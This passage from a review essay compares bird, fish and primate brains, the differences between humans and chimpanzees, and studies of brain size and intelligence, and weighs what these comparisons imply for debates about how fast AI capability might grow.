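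The same battery can also make capable animals look incapable. Parrots of four species, including the African grey, performed at chance level on every group of tasks, although African greys have counted and named objects in other research. One possible reason is familiarity, since the two people who tested the ravens had raised them, while the parrots' testers had not raised the parrots. Pika and colleagues do not claim that their results hold for ravens in general, and they point out that some tasks test only the beginnings of a skill. For instance, looking where a person looks counts towards the "theory of mind" score but doesn't require understanding what that person thinks.

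There is evidence for clever birds besides these eight ravens. Güntürkün and colleagues cite two reviews, covering eight and 28 areas of cognition, that both found corvids and parrots perform at a similar level to primates. As the previous section mentioned, ravens and crows also matched great apes at reaching around a transparent barrier. Corvids and parrots clearly perform in the same range as monkeys and apes on many laboratory tasks, but nobody has shown that they equal chimpanzees overall.

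Having a bird's brain is not enough to learn as well as corvids do. Pigeons can learn surprisingly hard tasks, but they need more trials, more examples to pick up an abstract rule, and more help to apply it to something new.

### Matching parrots with monkeys

We could test whether one brain design gets more from its neurons by comparing birds and primates that have equal numbers of them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, attempted this in *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) because it wanted to know how much a brain's design limits intelligence.

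Tegan McCaslin, who ran the study, chose two pairs of animals by the number of neurons in the whole brain:

| | Parrot | Monkey |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons | Blue-and-yellow macaw, 3.1 billion | Squirrel monkey, 3.2 billion |
| Fewer neurons | Grey parrot, 1.6 billion | Owl monkey, 1.5 billion |

She collected published reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild and summarised them by type of behaviour, removing clues to the species where she could. She then asked people to rate how cognitively complex each behaviour seemed. The 83 raters were 77 online workers and a panel of six that included McCaslin.

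When the ratings were weighted by how much each type of behaviour seemed to reveal about intelligence, the macaw and squirrel monkey scored higher than the grey parrot and owl monkey. Neither the parrots nor the monkeys did better as a group. Taken at face value, these ratings suggest that the number of neurons matters more than whether a brain is a bird's or a primate's.

But that result depends heavily on tool use. In the online workers' ratings, the macaw and squirrel monkey scored over 3.5 points higher than the grey parrot and owl monkey on tool use, while no gap on any other type of behaviour exceeded 1.5 points. The owl monkey scored higher than the macaw on navigation and choice of shelter. The tool-use gap arose because McCaslin found no reports of grey parrots or owl monkeys using tools in the wild. Grey parrots do use tools in captivity, so the lack of reports may be because wild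 ones are wary of new objects or because researchers haven't watched them enough.

The ratings are also weak evidence for other reasons. Most raters were not experts, and they judged short summaries rather than the animals. Much of the material on grey parrots came from two sources by the same author. Nobody has checked whether ratings like these match an animal's performance on tests, so for now they mainly measure how clever a description sounds. AI Impacts suggests trying the method on species whose order of intelligence is not in doubt, such as humans and chimpanzees.

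Matching the animals by whole-brain neurons also left them with different numbers of neurons in the pallium. Parrots have about 1.6 pallial neurons for each neuron in the cerebellum, compared with 0.26 in mammals, according to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*. The macaw therefore probably has more pallial neurons than the squirrel monkey. If each of those neurons contributed as much to ability as the monkey's, the macaw should have been more capable. But the measurements are too rough for a tie between the two animals to settle whether the neurons contribute equally.

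In *Primates vs birds* (2019), a short post about the study, McCaslin warned that it did not show that birds and primates have the same cognitive capacity per neuron. Scott Alexander went further in *Neurons And Intelligence*, a blog post about her work, writing that bird brains do just as well as ours "neuron for neuron" and inferring that the abilities of animal-like AI might grow roughly in line with computing power. The study can't support that inference because it compares only two brain sizes, a factor of two apart, which is far too narrow a range to tell whether ability grows faster than, slower than or in proportion to neuron number.

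### Similar circuits from different parts of the embryo

The brains of birds and mammals would be variations on one successful design if both groups had inherited their circuits for complex thought from a common ancestor, but if those circuits evolved separately, a workable design evolved at least twice.

Biologists disagreed for decades about whether birds and mammals inherited similar brain circuits from a common ancestor, partly because they looked at different evidence. In the 1960s, the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced connections in adult bird brains and found that a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) had circuits much like those of the mammalian cortex. He concluded that both groups had inherited them. Later, the anatomist Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the DVR and the cortex grow from different parts of the early pallium. He concluded that the two had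 evolved independently.

Two studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined these approaches. Both used single-cell RNA sequencing, which detects the genes that are active in each cell. Researchers can use these data to identify types of neuron and compare them between species and stages of development.

In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) recorded when each type of neuron formed in the embryos of chickens, mice and geckos, and where it ended up. The finished sensory circuits were alike in all three animals, but their neurons had formed at different times and in different parts of the brain.

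Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) compared brain cells across species in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*. Birds, mammals and reptiles share most types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen other neurons' activity. The excitatory neurons have diverged outside the hippocampus and nearby regions, which are important for memory. Zaremba told Quanta that "you can build the same circuits from different cell types."

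These studies make separate evolution much more likely, but birds and mammals still inherited neurons, many inhibitory cell types and, as a third study found, some of the DNA that controls how the pallium develops from a common ancestor. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development and wrote a commentary on the work, thinks Puelles was right, while Güntürkün thinks the findings fit Karten's ideas better.

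The findings are also more informative about sensory processing than about intelligence. Geckos have the circuits too, and few people would consider them as intelligent as ravens. Chickens were the only birds Rueda-Alaña and colleagues studied, so the results don't show what changed in the crow family to make its members unusually capable.

Octopus brains evolved separately from those of all vertebrates, yet octopuses can solve puzzles and unscrew jars, which suggests that more than one arrangement of neurons can support complex behaviour. Memory may be another example. Birds lack the direct link between the hippocampus and the prefrontal area that mammals use to store and retrieve memories, but chickadees can keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds.

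Similar abilities in differently built brains don't show that any design would work, or that all workable designs are equally good. A brain that works well enough can persist through evolution, even if a different brain would do more with the same neurons. We also see only the lineages that succeeded, so we can't count the designs that failed. Tosches thinks there are only a limited number of ways to build an intelligent brain, at least in vertebrates.

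Güntürkün and colleagues offer a speculative list of four features that differently built brains with similar abilities may share: many associative neurons, an area that works like the prefrontal cortex, a rich supply of the signalling chemical dopamine to the associative areas, and short bursts of activity that keep information in memory. Comparing clever and less clever species within each group would test the list better, since even pigeons have a prefrontal-like area, the NCL, with a dense dopamine supply.

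A design that works well in a small brain may also fail in a large one. AI Impacts notes that no bird has ever evolved a brain with as many neurons as a large primate's. This may be because birds must stay light enough to fly, or because their brain design stops working well beyond a certain size. We can't tell from ravens and parrots whether a bird-like brain with 16 billion pallial neurons would match a human one.

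### How little brain some tasks need

Some fish do something close to tool use with a brain weighing a fraction of a gram. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* (Estienne, Simion and colleagues, 2024) studied wrasses, a family of reef fish. A wrasse may carry a shellfish in its mouth to a suitable rock and slam it against the rock until it opens. This doesn't seem to be a fixed instinct, because some wrasses in aquariums use the same method to break up large food pellets.

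One of these species, *Thalassoma hardwicke*, has a brain of 0.13 g with about 117 million cells, including cells that aren't neurons. A raven has ten times as many neurons in its pallium alone. The wrasses are a reason to be cautious about the AI Impacts survey, because tool use largely decided its results. A small brain can be enough for behaviour that looks highly intelligent, though cracking a shell on a fixed rock is probably much easier than choosing a tool today for use tomorrow.

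The wrasses' brains also changed differently from those of clever birds and mammals. Their telencephalon, which contains the pallium, is larger than in other fish but doesn't hold a significantly greater share of the brain's cells. Much of the extra volume comes from thick bundles of fibres between the pallium and the inferior lobe, a structure that birds and mammals lack. Estienne and colleagues found no such connection in trout or zebrafish. They did find it in a cichlid, from another fish family with no reported tool use, so the connection alone can't be enough for tool use.

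Bees also learn, with only about a million neurons. Güntürkün and colleagues cite evidence that bees with larger brains learn better, so size may still matter among them. A brain that is large enough for one task can still be too small for many.

### More neurons, or more from each neuron?

Architecture could make a brain more capable by fitting more neurons into each gram or by getting more out of each neuron. Birds provide strong evidence that packing matters. Because bird neurons are small and tightly packed, a raven has nearly as many pallial neurons as a monkey with a far heavier brain. Bird species with more of these neurons also more often invent new ways of feeding.

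The evidence on what each neuron contributes is much weaker. As an illustration, if ability equalled the number of pallial neurons multiplied by the contribution of each, a raven's neurons would each have to contribute about six times as much as a chimpanzee's for the two animals to be equal (7.4 / 1.2). To equal a rhesus monkey, they would each have to contribute only 1.4 times as much as the monkey's (1.7 / 1.2). We can't tell from the ape test battery which figure is closer, because monkeys and apes score similarly on it.

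The six-layered cortex gives mammals no obvious advantage. If it gave them a large one, primates should clearly outperform birds with similar numbers of pallial neurons, but they don't in existing tests. Those tests could easily have missed a difference of perhaps 50% per neuron in either direction.

How tightly neurons are packed and how much each one contributes may not be fully separate either. Signals travel shorter distances between tightly packed neurons, and *Bird brains*, a commentary on the neuron counts, suggests that birds may process information faster as a result. If so, tighter packing would give a bird more neurons and also increase what each one contributes.

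## What separates humans from chimpanzees: size, wiring or culture?

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only about 6 million years ago, so the two species' brains are much more alike than those of crows and monkeys. Yet only humans have built cities and laboratories. Researchers usually explain this difference by the size of the human brain, the way its regions connect, or the knowledge that each generation inherits from earlier ones.

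The explanations based on size, wiring and culture overlap. The evidence best fits the view that a larger and partly rewired brain allowed humans to accumulate knowledge, and that this accumulated knowledge produced most of the growth in human power over the past 12,000 years.

### A larger brain of the same kind

The human cortex has more than twice as many neurons as the chimpanzee's, and its cells broadly follow the usual primate pattern. *Understanding the human brain*, by DeCasien, Barton and Higham, estimates that the whole human brain has about two and a half times as many neurons as a great ape's. The extra neurons could improve memory, learning and planning at the same time. If language or science requires each of these to reach a certain level, a general improvement could produce abilities that look entirely new.

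Fossils suggest that brain size can't be the whole explanation. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, describes *Homo floresiensis*, a human relative about a metre tall that lived on an Indonesian island between roughly 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. Its brain was around 430 cm³, similar to a chimpanzee's, but it could make sophisticated tools. Stone tools show only some of what a species could do, and we can't test the memory of an extinct one. Still, *Homo floresiensis* seems to have done more with a brain of that size than chimpanzees do.

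Extra brain tissue may also serve particular tasks rather than general thinking. DeCasien and colleagues report that vision takes up more than half of the neocortex in some monkeys and apes. Across primates, the relative sizes of two visual structures explain about 35% to 45% of the variation in relative brain size. So a group of primates can evolve larger brains largely because seeing better helps them find fruit. DeCasien and colleagues doubt that evolution ever selected for a single general capacity that brain size measures.

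### New connections and new genes

A chimpanzee brain enlarged to human size might not work like a human one. Yudkowsky argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that most of the difference between the two species is almost certainly "algorithmic", meaning it lies in how the brain processes information. He reasons that natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging an early ancestor's brain had been enough to produce a human, humans would have evolved much sooner.

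That argument is weaker than it looks, because larger brains have drawbacks. The adult human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, and a large head makes birth difficult. Either problem could have slowed the evolution of larger brains for millions of years, even if size was all that was missing. Direct comparisons of human and chimpanzee brain wiring provide better evidence that wiring matters.

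In *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas*, Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues (2025) compared 30 humans, 23 chimpanzees and eight macaques using diffusion MRI, which traces bundles of nerve fibres from the way water moves along them. They estimated how strongly each point on the cortex connects to each of 18 bundles that all three species have, giving every point a profile of 18 numbers.

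For each point on the human cortex, the researchers then searched the whole chimpanzee cortex for the most similar profile. They measured how far apart two profiles are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln(p<sub>i</sub> / q<sub>i</sub>)

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of the human point's connections that go to bundle i, and q<sub>i</sub> is the same share for the chimpanzee point. D is zero when the two profiles are identical. If a human point had 80% of its connections with one bundle and 20% with another, and the best chimpanzee match had 50% with each, D would be about 0.19. A high value even for the best match means no part of the chimpanzee cortex has similar connections.

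The region that differed most was the middle temporal gyrus, on the side of the brain. A bundle of nerve fibers called the arcuate fasciculus extends far into this region in humans but barely does in the other two species. *Evolutionary Convergence of the Arcuate Fasciculus in Marmosets and Humans* compares four species with a similar method and also finds that the arcuate reaches the middle temporal regions only in humans.

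Bryant and colleagues found other large differences where the temporal and parietal lobes meet and in the upper part of the frontal lobe. They then searched a database of brain-imaging studies for the tasks that activate each region in people. The left middle temporal region was linked to language and the right one to emotion. The area where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet was linked to social cognition, and the frontal areas to reasoning, working memory and spatial tasks.

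These links show only that a region takes part in a task, not that the new connections made the ability possible. The human scans were also finer than the chimpanzee scans, with points 1.25 mm apart instead of 1.8 mm and more directions of measurement, so the method may have missed some thin chimpanzee fibres. Bryant and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on how they defined each bundle and that all their chimpanzees were female.

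Even if the wiring differences are real, they may partly result from size, because a larger brain may need different long-distance connections to keep its regions working together. To separate the effects of size and wiring, we would need to know what a chimpanzee brain would look like at 1,460 g, and no such brain exists.

Genetic evidence makes size and wiring even harder to separate. Humans have working copies of two genes, ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL, that chimpanzees lack. In laboratory experiments, both enlarge the pool of precursor cells that divide to produce cortical neurons. These genes change the instructions for building a brain, but their main known effect is to increase its size.

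### Is the human prefrontal cortex unusually large?

The prefrontal cortex was long the favourite candidate for a special human brain region. It takes up a larger proportion of the cortex in humans than in other primates, but so would any region that grows faster than the rest as brains get bigger. Researchers disagree about whether it is larger than we should expect in a primate with a brain as big as ours.

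DeCasien and colleagues cite several studies that found the human prefrontal cortex is not unusually large, as well as evidence that it contains no more neurons than expected. Mahon reaches a similar view of the frontal lobe as a whole. Other researchers do find an unusually large prefrontal cortex, but as with EQ, the result depends on the comparison. For instance, some compare it with the primary visual cortex, which is relatively small in humans and so makes other regions look large.

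DeCasien and colleagues call the issue unresolved until researchers agree on where the region begins and what to compare it with. Barton is not a neutral reviewer here, since he co-wrote a 2013 paper titled *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*. Bryant and colleagues provide some independent support for looking outside the prefrontal cortex. They found no clear difference between humans and chimpanzees in the connections of the lower prefrontal cortex, although both species differ from macaques there. They infer that the prefrontal cortex changed first, in the ancestors we share with chimpanzees, and that the temporal lobe changed later, in the human line.

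If the human prefrontal cortex is only as large as expected for a primate brain of its size, then humans lack one of their supposed special features and look more like enlarged apes. But a region of ordinary size can still have unusual connections, so this result would count only against the version of the wiring explanation that depends on a disproportionately large prefrontal cortex.

### Knowledge that accumulates

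Chimpanzees learn some habits from each other, but there is little sign that their techniques improve from generation to generation. Human techniques do improve this way, a process researchers call cumulative culture. Someone who makes a bow, cooks a poisonous root safely or solves an equation uses discoveries that thousands of people made over many generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that cumulative culture explains our success better than individual brainpower does.

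A small difference between individuals could produce a large difference in what their groups know. Suppose a group has K skills, each generation passes on a fraction f of them, and each generation invents d new ones. The next generation then has fK + d skills, and the number stops growing when

K = d / (1 − f)

If each generation invents one skill and passes on 90% of what it knows, the group settles at 10 skills. If it passes on 99%, it settles at 100. The second group invents no more than the first and is only 10% better at passing skills on, but it ends up with ten times as many.

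This is only an illustration, and the real gap could be larger because skills build on each other. It shows why a civilization's achievements are a poor measure of how clever its members are. It also shows that culture can't be the whole explanation, because something about humans must make f or d higher than in chimpanzees. One possibility is a specific talent for learning from others.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

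Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether humans have a special talent for learning from others or simply more general intelligence than apes. They reasoned that more general intelligence should put young children ahead of apes on every kind of task, while a special talent for learning from others should put them ahead on social tasks before physical ones.

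The researchers tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 and 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10. The children had been talking for about a year. The apes lived in African and Indonesian sanctuaries and had grown up in close contact with people. Each participant did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total over several days.

Pika and colleagues later adapted this battery for ravens. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, including using a stick to reach a reward and working out from a rattling noise which container held one. Six tasks were social. In one, the experimenter showed how to solve a problem whose solution was not obvious, and then the participant tried it. Another tested whether participants could tell what someone was trying and failing to do.

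| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Species explained 72% of the variation in social scores but only 14% of the variation in physical scores. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills for taking part in a culture, and that the results do not support the idea of a general advantage.

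Much of the children's lead in the social score comes from one task, social learning, which involves copying a demonstration. The score is the average of three groups of tasks, and social learning is a group by itself, with only three trials. Without it, the children would average about 69% and the chimpanzees about 49%, so the lead would fall from 38 percentage points to 20. That is still a large lead, and the children did better on five of the six social tasks.

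The tie on physical tasks depends even more on one task, using a stick to reach a reward. Chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and children 23%. This task counted as much as each of the other causality tasks, although each participant had only one attempt. The children did clearly better on the other three causality tasks. Without the stick task, the children's physical average rises to about 73% and the chimpanzees' falls slightly to 67%.

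Guessing also narrows the gap between the physical scores. Herrmann and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little, because participants could get many answers right by chance. In a two-choice task, for example, someone who knows the answer on 22% of trials and guesses on the rest will score 61% on average, and someone who knows it on 70% will score 85%. A 48-point gap in knowledge therefore shrinks to a 24-point gap in scores.

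Herrmann and colleagues themselves offer another reading of the causality results. Humans may have a talent for understanding hidden causes of all kinds, including other people's thoughts. This talent would be broader than a social one but narrower than general intelligence.

The researchers report that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant effect of using a human experimenter, which is evidence against the idea that the apes did badly because a human tested them. The children were also shyer than the apes about new people and objects, so boldness can't explain their lead.

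The main limitation is the children's age. Herrmann and colleagues chose toddlers because older children have learned numbers, writing and other skills from their culture, which would make a comparison of natural ability unfair. But toddlers' brains are still growing. According to Mahon, the human brain reaches half its adult size by the end of the first year and full size at five or six. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average. If a larger brain brings a general advantage, the children might have been too young to show it.

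Testing older children would not help, because a lead at six could come from either brain growth or schooling. Even at two and a half, the children had been learning from people all their lives, so some of their social lead may come from practice. The study is good evidence that the human advantage appears early and strongly in learning from others, but weak evidence that adults have no general advantage. The test battery may also be too easy or too coarse to reveal a general advantage, since monkeys later did about as well as apes on most of it.

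### Large brains and late farming

If brains gave humans their power, the effect came long after brains reached their modern size. Mahon reports that brain volume in the human line rose from about 450 cm³ in *Australopithecus*, around 3 million years ago, to between 1,350 and 1,500 cm³ in modern humans and Neanderthals. People with brains of modern size were living as hunter-gatherers well over 100,000 years ago. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, writing about 5,000 years ago and modern science about 400 years ago. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and died out about 40,000 years ago without ever farming.

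Those who favour size can argue that a large brain was necessary, but that its abilities took time, contact with other people and luck to appear. That may well be true, but then something other than size explains when they appeared.

Wiring at first seems a better explanation than size, because brain shape kept changing after brain size had reached the modern range. Modern humans have rounder skulls than Neanderthals, with larger parietal and cerebellar regions, and this shape reached its present range only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. If the new shape reflects improved wiring, that could explain why art and more complex tools became common long after brains had grown.

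A genetic change can't easily explain why people began farming. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, including the Middle East, China and the Americas, within a few thousand years of each other. Their ancestors had already been living far apart for a long time, so a new gene would have had to arise separately in each population. The time between the first farms and the first laboratories was also too short for evolution to have substantially changed the brain's structure.

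According to the cultural explanation, knowledge grew slowly while people lived in small, scattered groups that often lost what they had learned, then faster as populations grew and writing preserved discoveries. This fits the acceleration well but leaves open why the slow phase lasted so long and why farming appeared in distant places at about the same time. A common answer to both is the end of the last ice age, an environmental rather than cultural change that made farming easier by making the climate warmer and more stable.

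Human brain size and wiring stayed nearly constant over the last 12,000 years while human power grew enormously, so changes in the brain can't explain that growth. But both brains and culture differed between chimpanzees and the hunter-gatherers of 50,000 years ago. That gap can't be divided into a share due to brains and a share due to culture, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into shares due to its width and height. Yudkowsky accepts much the same point when he considers the objection that brains and communication have a "joint causal dependency".

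### Why the comparison affects AI forecasts

Takeoff speed is how fast AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces one long-running dispute about it to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that AI would change the world gradually, as farming and industry had. Yudkowsky's side often uses chimpanzees as an example, and *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that he did so in his 2017 reply to Chollet.

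The simplest argument from brain size implies a fast takeoff. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and developers can triple the size of an AI system quickly. At Kearns's figure of tenfold growth every 1.2 years, training compute triples in about seven months. If greater size improves AI as much as it improved brains, a system could go from chimpanzee level to human level, or from human level to something far above it, in less than a year.

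Compute is a poor match for brain size, because more compute also allows training on more data. More importantly, if humans' advantage over chimpanzees depended on new wiring, AI developers would have to discover something equivalent, which might take months or decades. If it depended on accumulated knowledge, making a single system larger would not be enough to give it the same advantage.

Because human brains have few special features, AI developers may need few new designs to match human ability. If a few small changes in the brain produced the whole human advantage, small changes in AI could also have very large effects. But if culture produced most of the advantage, the effects of those small brain changes took many thousands of years to appear.

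### What natural selection reveals about brain size

Yudkowsky thinks we can learn little from the difference in brain size alone, because the wiring changed too. Instead, he asks why brains grew at all. Energy that goes to the brain can't go to muscles, the immune system or offspring, so natural selection should settle on a brain size at which a little more energy does as much good in the brain as anywhere else.

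Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were of little use, natural selection would favor a smaller brain that used less energy. Human brains grew instead, and Yudkowsky infers that better wiring must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. He compares this with the Jevons paradox in economics, where more efficient lighting can lead people to buy so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

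A simple model shows how much follows from this. Let the benefit of a brain of size B be a√B, where a is the quality of its wiring, and let its cost be cB, where c is the value of the energy elsewhere in the body. The net benefit, a√B − cB, is greatest when another gram brings exactly what it costs, which means

a / (2√B) = c, so B = a² / (4c²)

If a rises by a factor of 1.8, the best brain size rises by 1.8² = 3.24, close to the ratio between human and chimpanzee brains. In this model, brain size can therefore triple even though each added gram brings less benefit than the one before, as long as the wiring improves. Yudkowsky agrees that we can learn very little from his argument about how much a larger brain would achieve with the same wiring.

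The model also shows a gap in the argument, because brain size rises just as much if a stays the same and c falls by a factor of 1.8. Mahon describes several ways this could have happened. Meat and marrow gave early humans more energy, cooking made food easier to digest, and a smaller gut may have freed energy for the brain. She also mentions that the large brains of early *Homo* may have been an unintended result of a change in mothers' diets.

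Yudkowsky could answer that the extra energy might have gone into bigger muscles or more children instead, so extra brain tissue must still have been worth having. That is right, and it means the returns to brain size had not collapsed by the time brains reached three times the size of an ape's. But it does not establish his claim that the returns had risen.

Some evidence also suggests that brain size stopped increasing. Yudkowsky notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans and infers that very recent evolution has not strongly selected for larger brains. This may be because extra brain tissue stopped making people cleverer or because being cleverer stopped leading to more surviving children, but we can't tell which from brain sizes alone.

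### Was evolution aiming at technology?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, disputes a different step. Even if larger brains helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, he argues, evolution was hardly selecting for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, because these contribute little to a chimpanzee's success. He concludes that we should not be surprised if some simple change would make chimpanzees much better at all three.

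On this view, human abilities took off when they began to matter for survival. According to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, the main premise is that evolution optimises for fitness, and intelligence increases only when it happens to help. AI developers, by contrast, want systems that can write software and do research, and they reward progress towards this from the start. They should find the simple improvements early, so usefulness should rise more gradually than it did in our ancestors.

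Christiano replies by disputing the premise that a modest improvement in a mind produces a sudden leap in technology regardless of the process that improves it. Comparisons between primates give this objection some support. DeCasien and colleagues report that in recent large studies, features such as diet, home range and whether a species is active by day or night predict relative brain size better than social life does. If brains grew largely to help animals find food, their growth is a poor guide to what happens when people deliberately try to build a mind that can do science.

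The reply is weaker if developers also overlook simple improvements. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make* grants that such changes to chimpanzees probably existed, but asks whether humans would miss the equivalent changes to AI. Evolution missed them because it selects only for immediate gains in fitness, and culture may bring few of those at first, whereas people can look further ahead.

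But people can aim only at what they know how to measure. Predicting the next word is not the same as making discoveries, and a company that rewards high test scores may neglect an ability that no test covers. If such an ability were as important as learning from others was for humans, adding it could still cause a jump. Christiano's argument is a good reason not to treat the human case as a rule for AI, but whether AI progresses smoothly depends on how well developers choose their targets.

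### Can the jump happen twice?

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) rejects the idea that AI will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. He argues that the gap in understanding and technology between modern humans and chimpanzees is in an important sense "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". Humans have symbolic language, which chimpanzees lack. An AI may use language better than we do, but it can't be the first to acquire it.

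The usual comparison also sets people who have inherited a civilization against apes who have inherited almost nothing. No human could reach the Moon alone. A fairer comparison would put a few people without tools, schooling or language next to a few chimpanzees, and the people might not look very powerful. Chimpanzees are cleverer than most other mammals but have not gained control over them, so power doesn't seem to rise smoothly with intelligence.

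Vinding questions whether the jump is repeatable, and Yudkowsky had already considered a version of this objection. He accepts that if the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold humans have crossed, we can't expect the same gain from crossing it again. But he suggests that we may be only 1% of the way past it. People pass on skills slowly and badly through speech and writing, whereas AI systems could copy themselves and transfer what they have learned directly. He also points to the printing press, which came thousands of years after writing and seems to have brought larger gains than writing did, although it only improved on something humans could already do.

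Yudkowsky then raises the counterargument that the first 1% may have brought more than the remaining 99% will, because any ability to accumulate knowledge is so much better than none. In the model of skills, raising the fraction that each generation passes on from 90% to 99% multiplies a group's skills by ten, and raising it to 99.9% multiplies them by ten again. Better transmission keeps adding skills as long as lost knowledge is the bottleneck, so the disagreement depends on whether it still is. With libraries and computers, the bottleneck is more likely to be the rate of new discoveries, in which case more faithful copying would add much less.

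So Vinding is right that the chimpanzee comparison can't show that another jump is coming, because humans have already made the change that produced much of the gap. But he would need a further argument to show that AI can't make large gains of its own.

Pope describes and rejects a related version of the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. On this version, evolution built human minds, and humans then gained abilities far faster than evolution could have added them. Training might likewise produce something inside an AI that improves much faster than training improves the AI.

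Cumulative culture is also a reason to doubt that language models will make a leap like the one humans made. Humans improved so quickly partly because each generation began to inherit the discoveries of the one before, which animals had hardly ever done. A language model already learns much of what our ancestors took thousands of years to accumulate during its training, so it can't gain that advantage a second time.

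## Do larger-brained individuals do better than others of their species?

Comparing larger-brained and smaller-brained members of one species comes closer to isolating the effect of size than comparing humans with chimpanzees, because members of a species share the same basic brain design and often grow up in similar surroundings. On average, people with larger brains score higher on intelligence tests, and guppies bred for larger brains learn some tasks faster. Both advantages are modest, and because brain size varies so little within a species, they are weak evidence about what a far larger brain could do.

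### Breeding guppies for larger brains

With most animals, researchers have to rely on natural differences in brain size, but guppies, which are small tropical fish, breed fast enough for a breeding experiment. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* describes how researchers bred large-brained and small-brained lines. They let 75 pairs breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They scored each pair by how far the parents' brains were above or below the size expected for their bodies. Offspring of the top 25% of pairs started the large-brained line, and offspring of the bottom 25% started the small-brained one. The team repeated the selection in later generations, never mated siblings, and ran the procedure three times with separate groups of 75 pairs.

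After two generations, brains in the large-brained lines were 7.7% larger in males and 9.0% larger in females, relative to body size. By the fourth generation the gap was 13.6%, according to *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size*. Caspar and colleagues cite a 2019 count showing that the number of neurons had changed to match.

The large-brained fish then did better on several tests. Large-brained females learned a task involving numbers better than small-brained females did. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defend this result in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013) against two critics who doubted that it showed better learning. In *A larger brain confers a benefit* (2014), Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues found that large-brained males were faster to learn the route through a maze to a female. Large-brained guppies also had an advantage in choosing mates and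 surviving predators.

*Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports a different result from a harder test. Female guppies had to choose between two colours, and the researchers switched the correct colour ten times. A fish that worked out the pattern could change its choice soon after each switch instead of relearning the colours from scratch. The researchers expected larger brains to help with this, but brain size did not predict which strategy a fish used.

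The guppy experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed brain size themselves. But selecting for brain size can change other traits too. *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* links larger brains in these lines to a more "proactive" personality. A bolder fish may reach the end of a maze sooner without having learned more.

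There are also only six lines. Fish within a line are related, and a small breeding population can become better or worse at learning by chance. If brain size had no effect, the large-brained line would still beat its small-brained counterpart in all three replicates one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). Breeding new lines could solve this problem, but testing more fish from the same lines can't.

### Why mice may differ

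In 2020, Neves and colleagues looked for a link between neuron number and behavioural performance in laboratory mice and, according to Caspar and colleagues, did not find one. Caspar and colleagues call the combined evidence from guppies, mice and humans "equivocal".

Another mouse study may help explain why brain size can be a poor guide to ability within a species. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* used the isotropic fractionator to count neurons in the brains of 19 male mice, all born in the same week. Mice with larger brains did not have more neurons. Brain mass therefore seems to be a poor stand-in for neuron number among mice, even though the two rise together across species.

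With 19 animals, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 before we can confidently distinguish it from chance, so the study could have missed a moderate link. If the result also holds for people, we may learn little from brain scans about how many neurons a person has, because scans measure volume.

### Brain scans and intelligence tests

Researchers have measured the link between brain size and intelligence in people for decades, and their estimates have mostly fallen. The first study to use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and test scores in 40 college students, according to *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2018). A correlation of 1 would mean that brain volume predicts test scores perfectly, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship.

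Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) published the largest synthesis, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*. They pooled 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and compared their result with three earlier syntheses, by McDaniel, by a team that Pietschnig led, and by Gignac and Bates.

| Study | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First MRI study, 1991 | 40 | 0.51 |
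| McDaniel, 2005 | 1,530 | 0.33 |
| Pietschnig's earlier synthesis, 2015 | about 8,000 | 0.24 |
| Gignac and Bates, 2017 | 1,758 | 0.31, or about 0.40 with the best tests |
| Nave and colleagues, 2018 | 13,608 | 0.19 |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, 2022, healthy people only | 23,403 | 0.24 |

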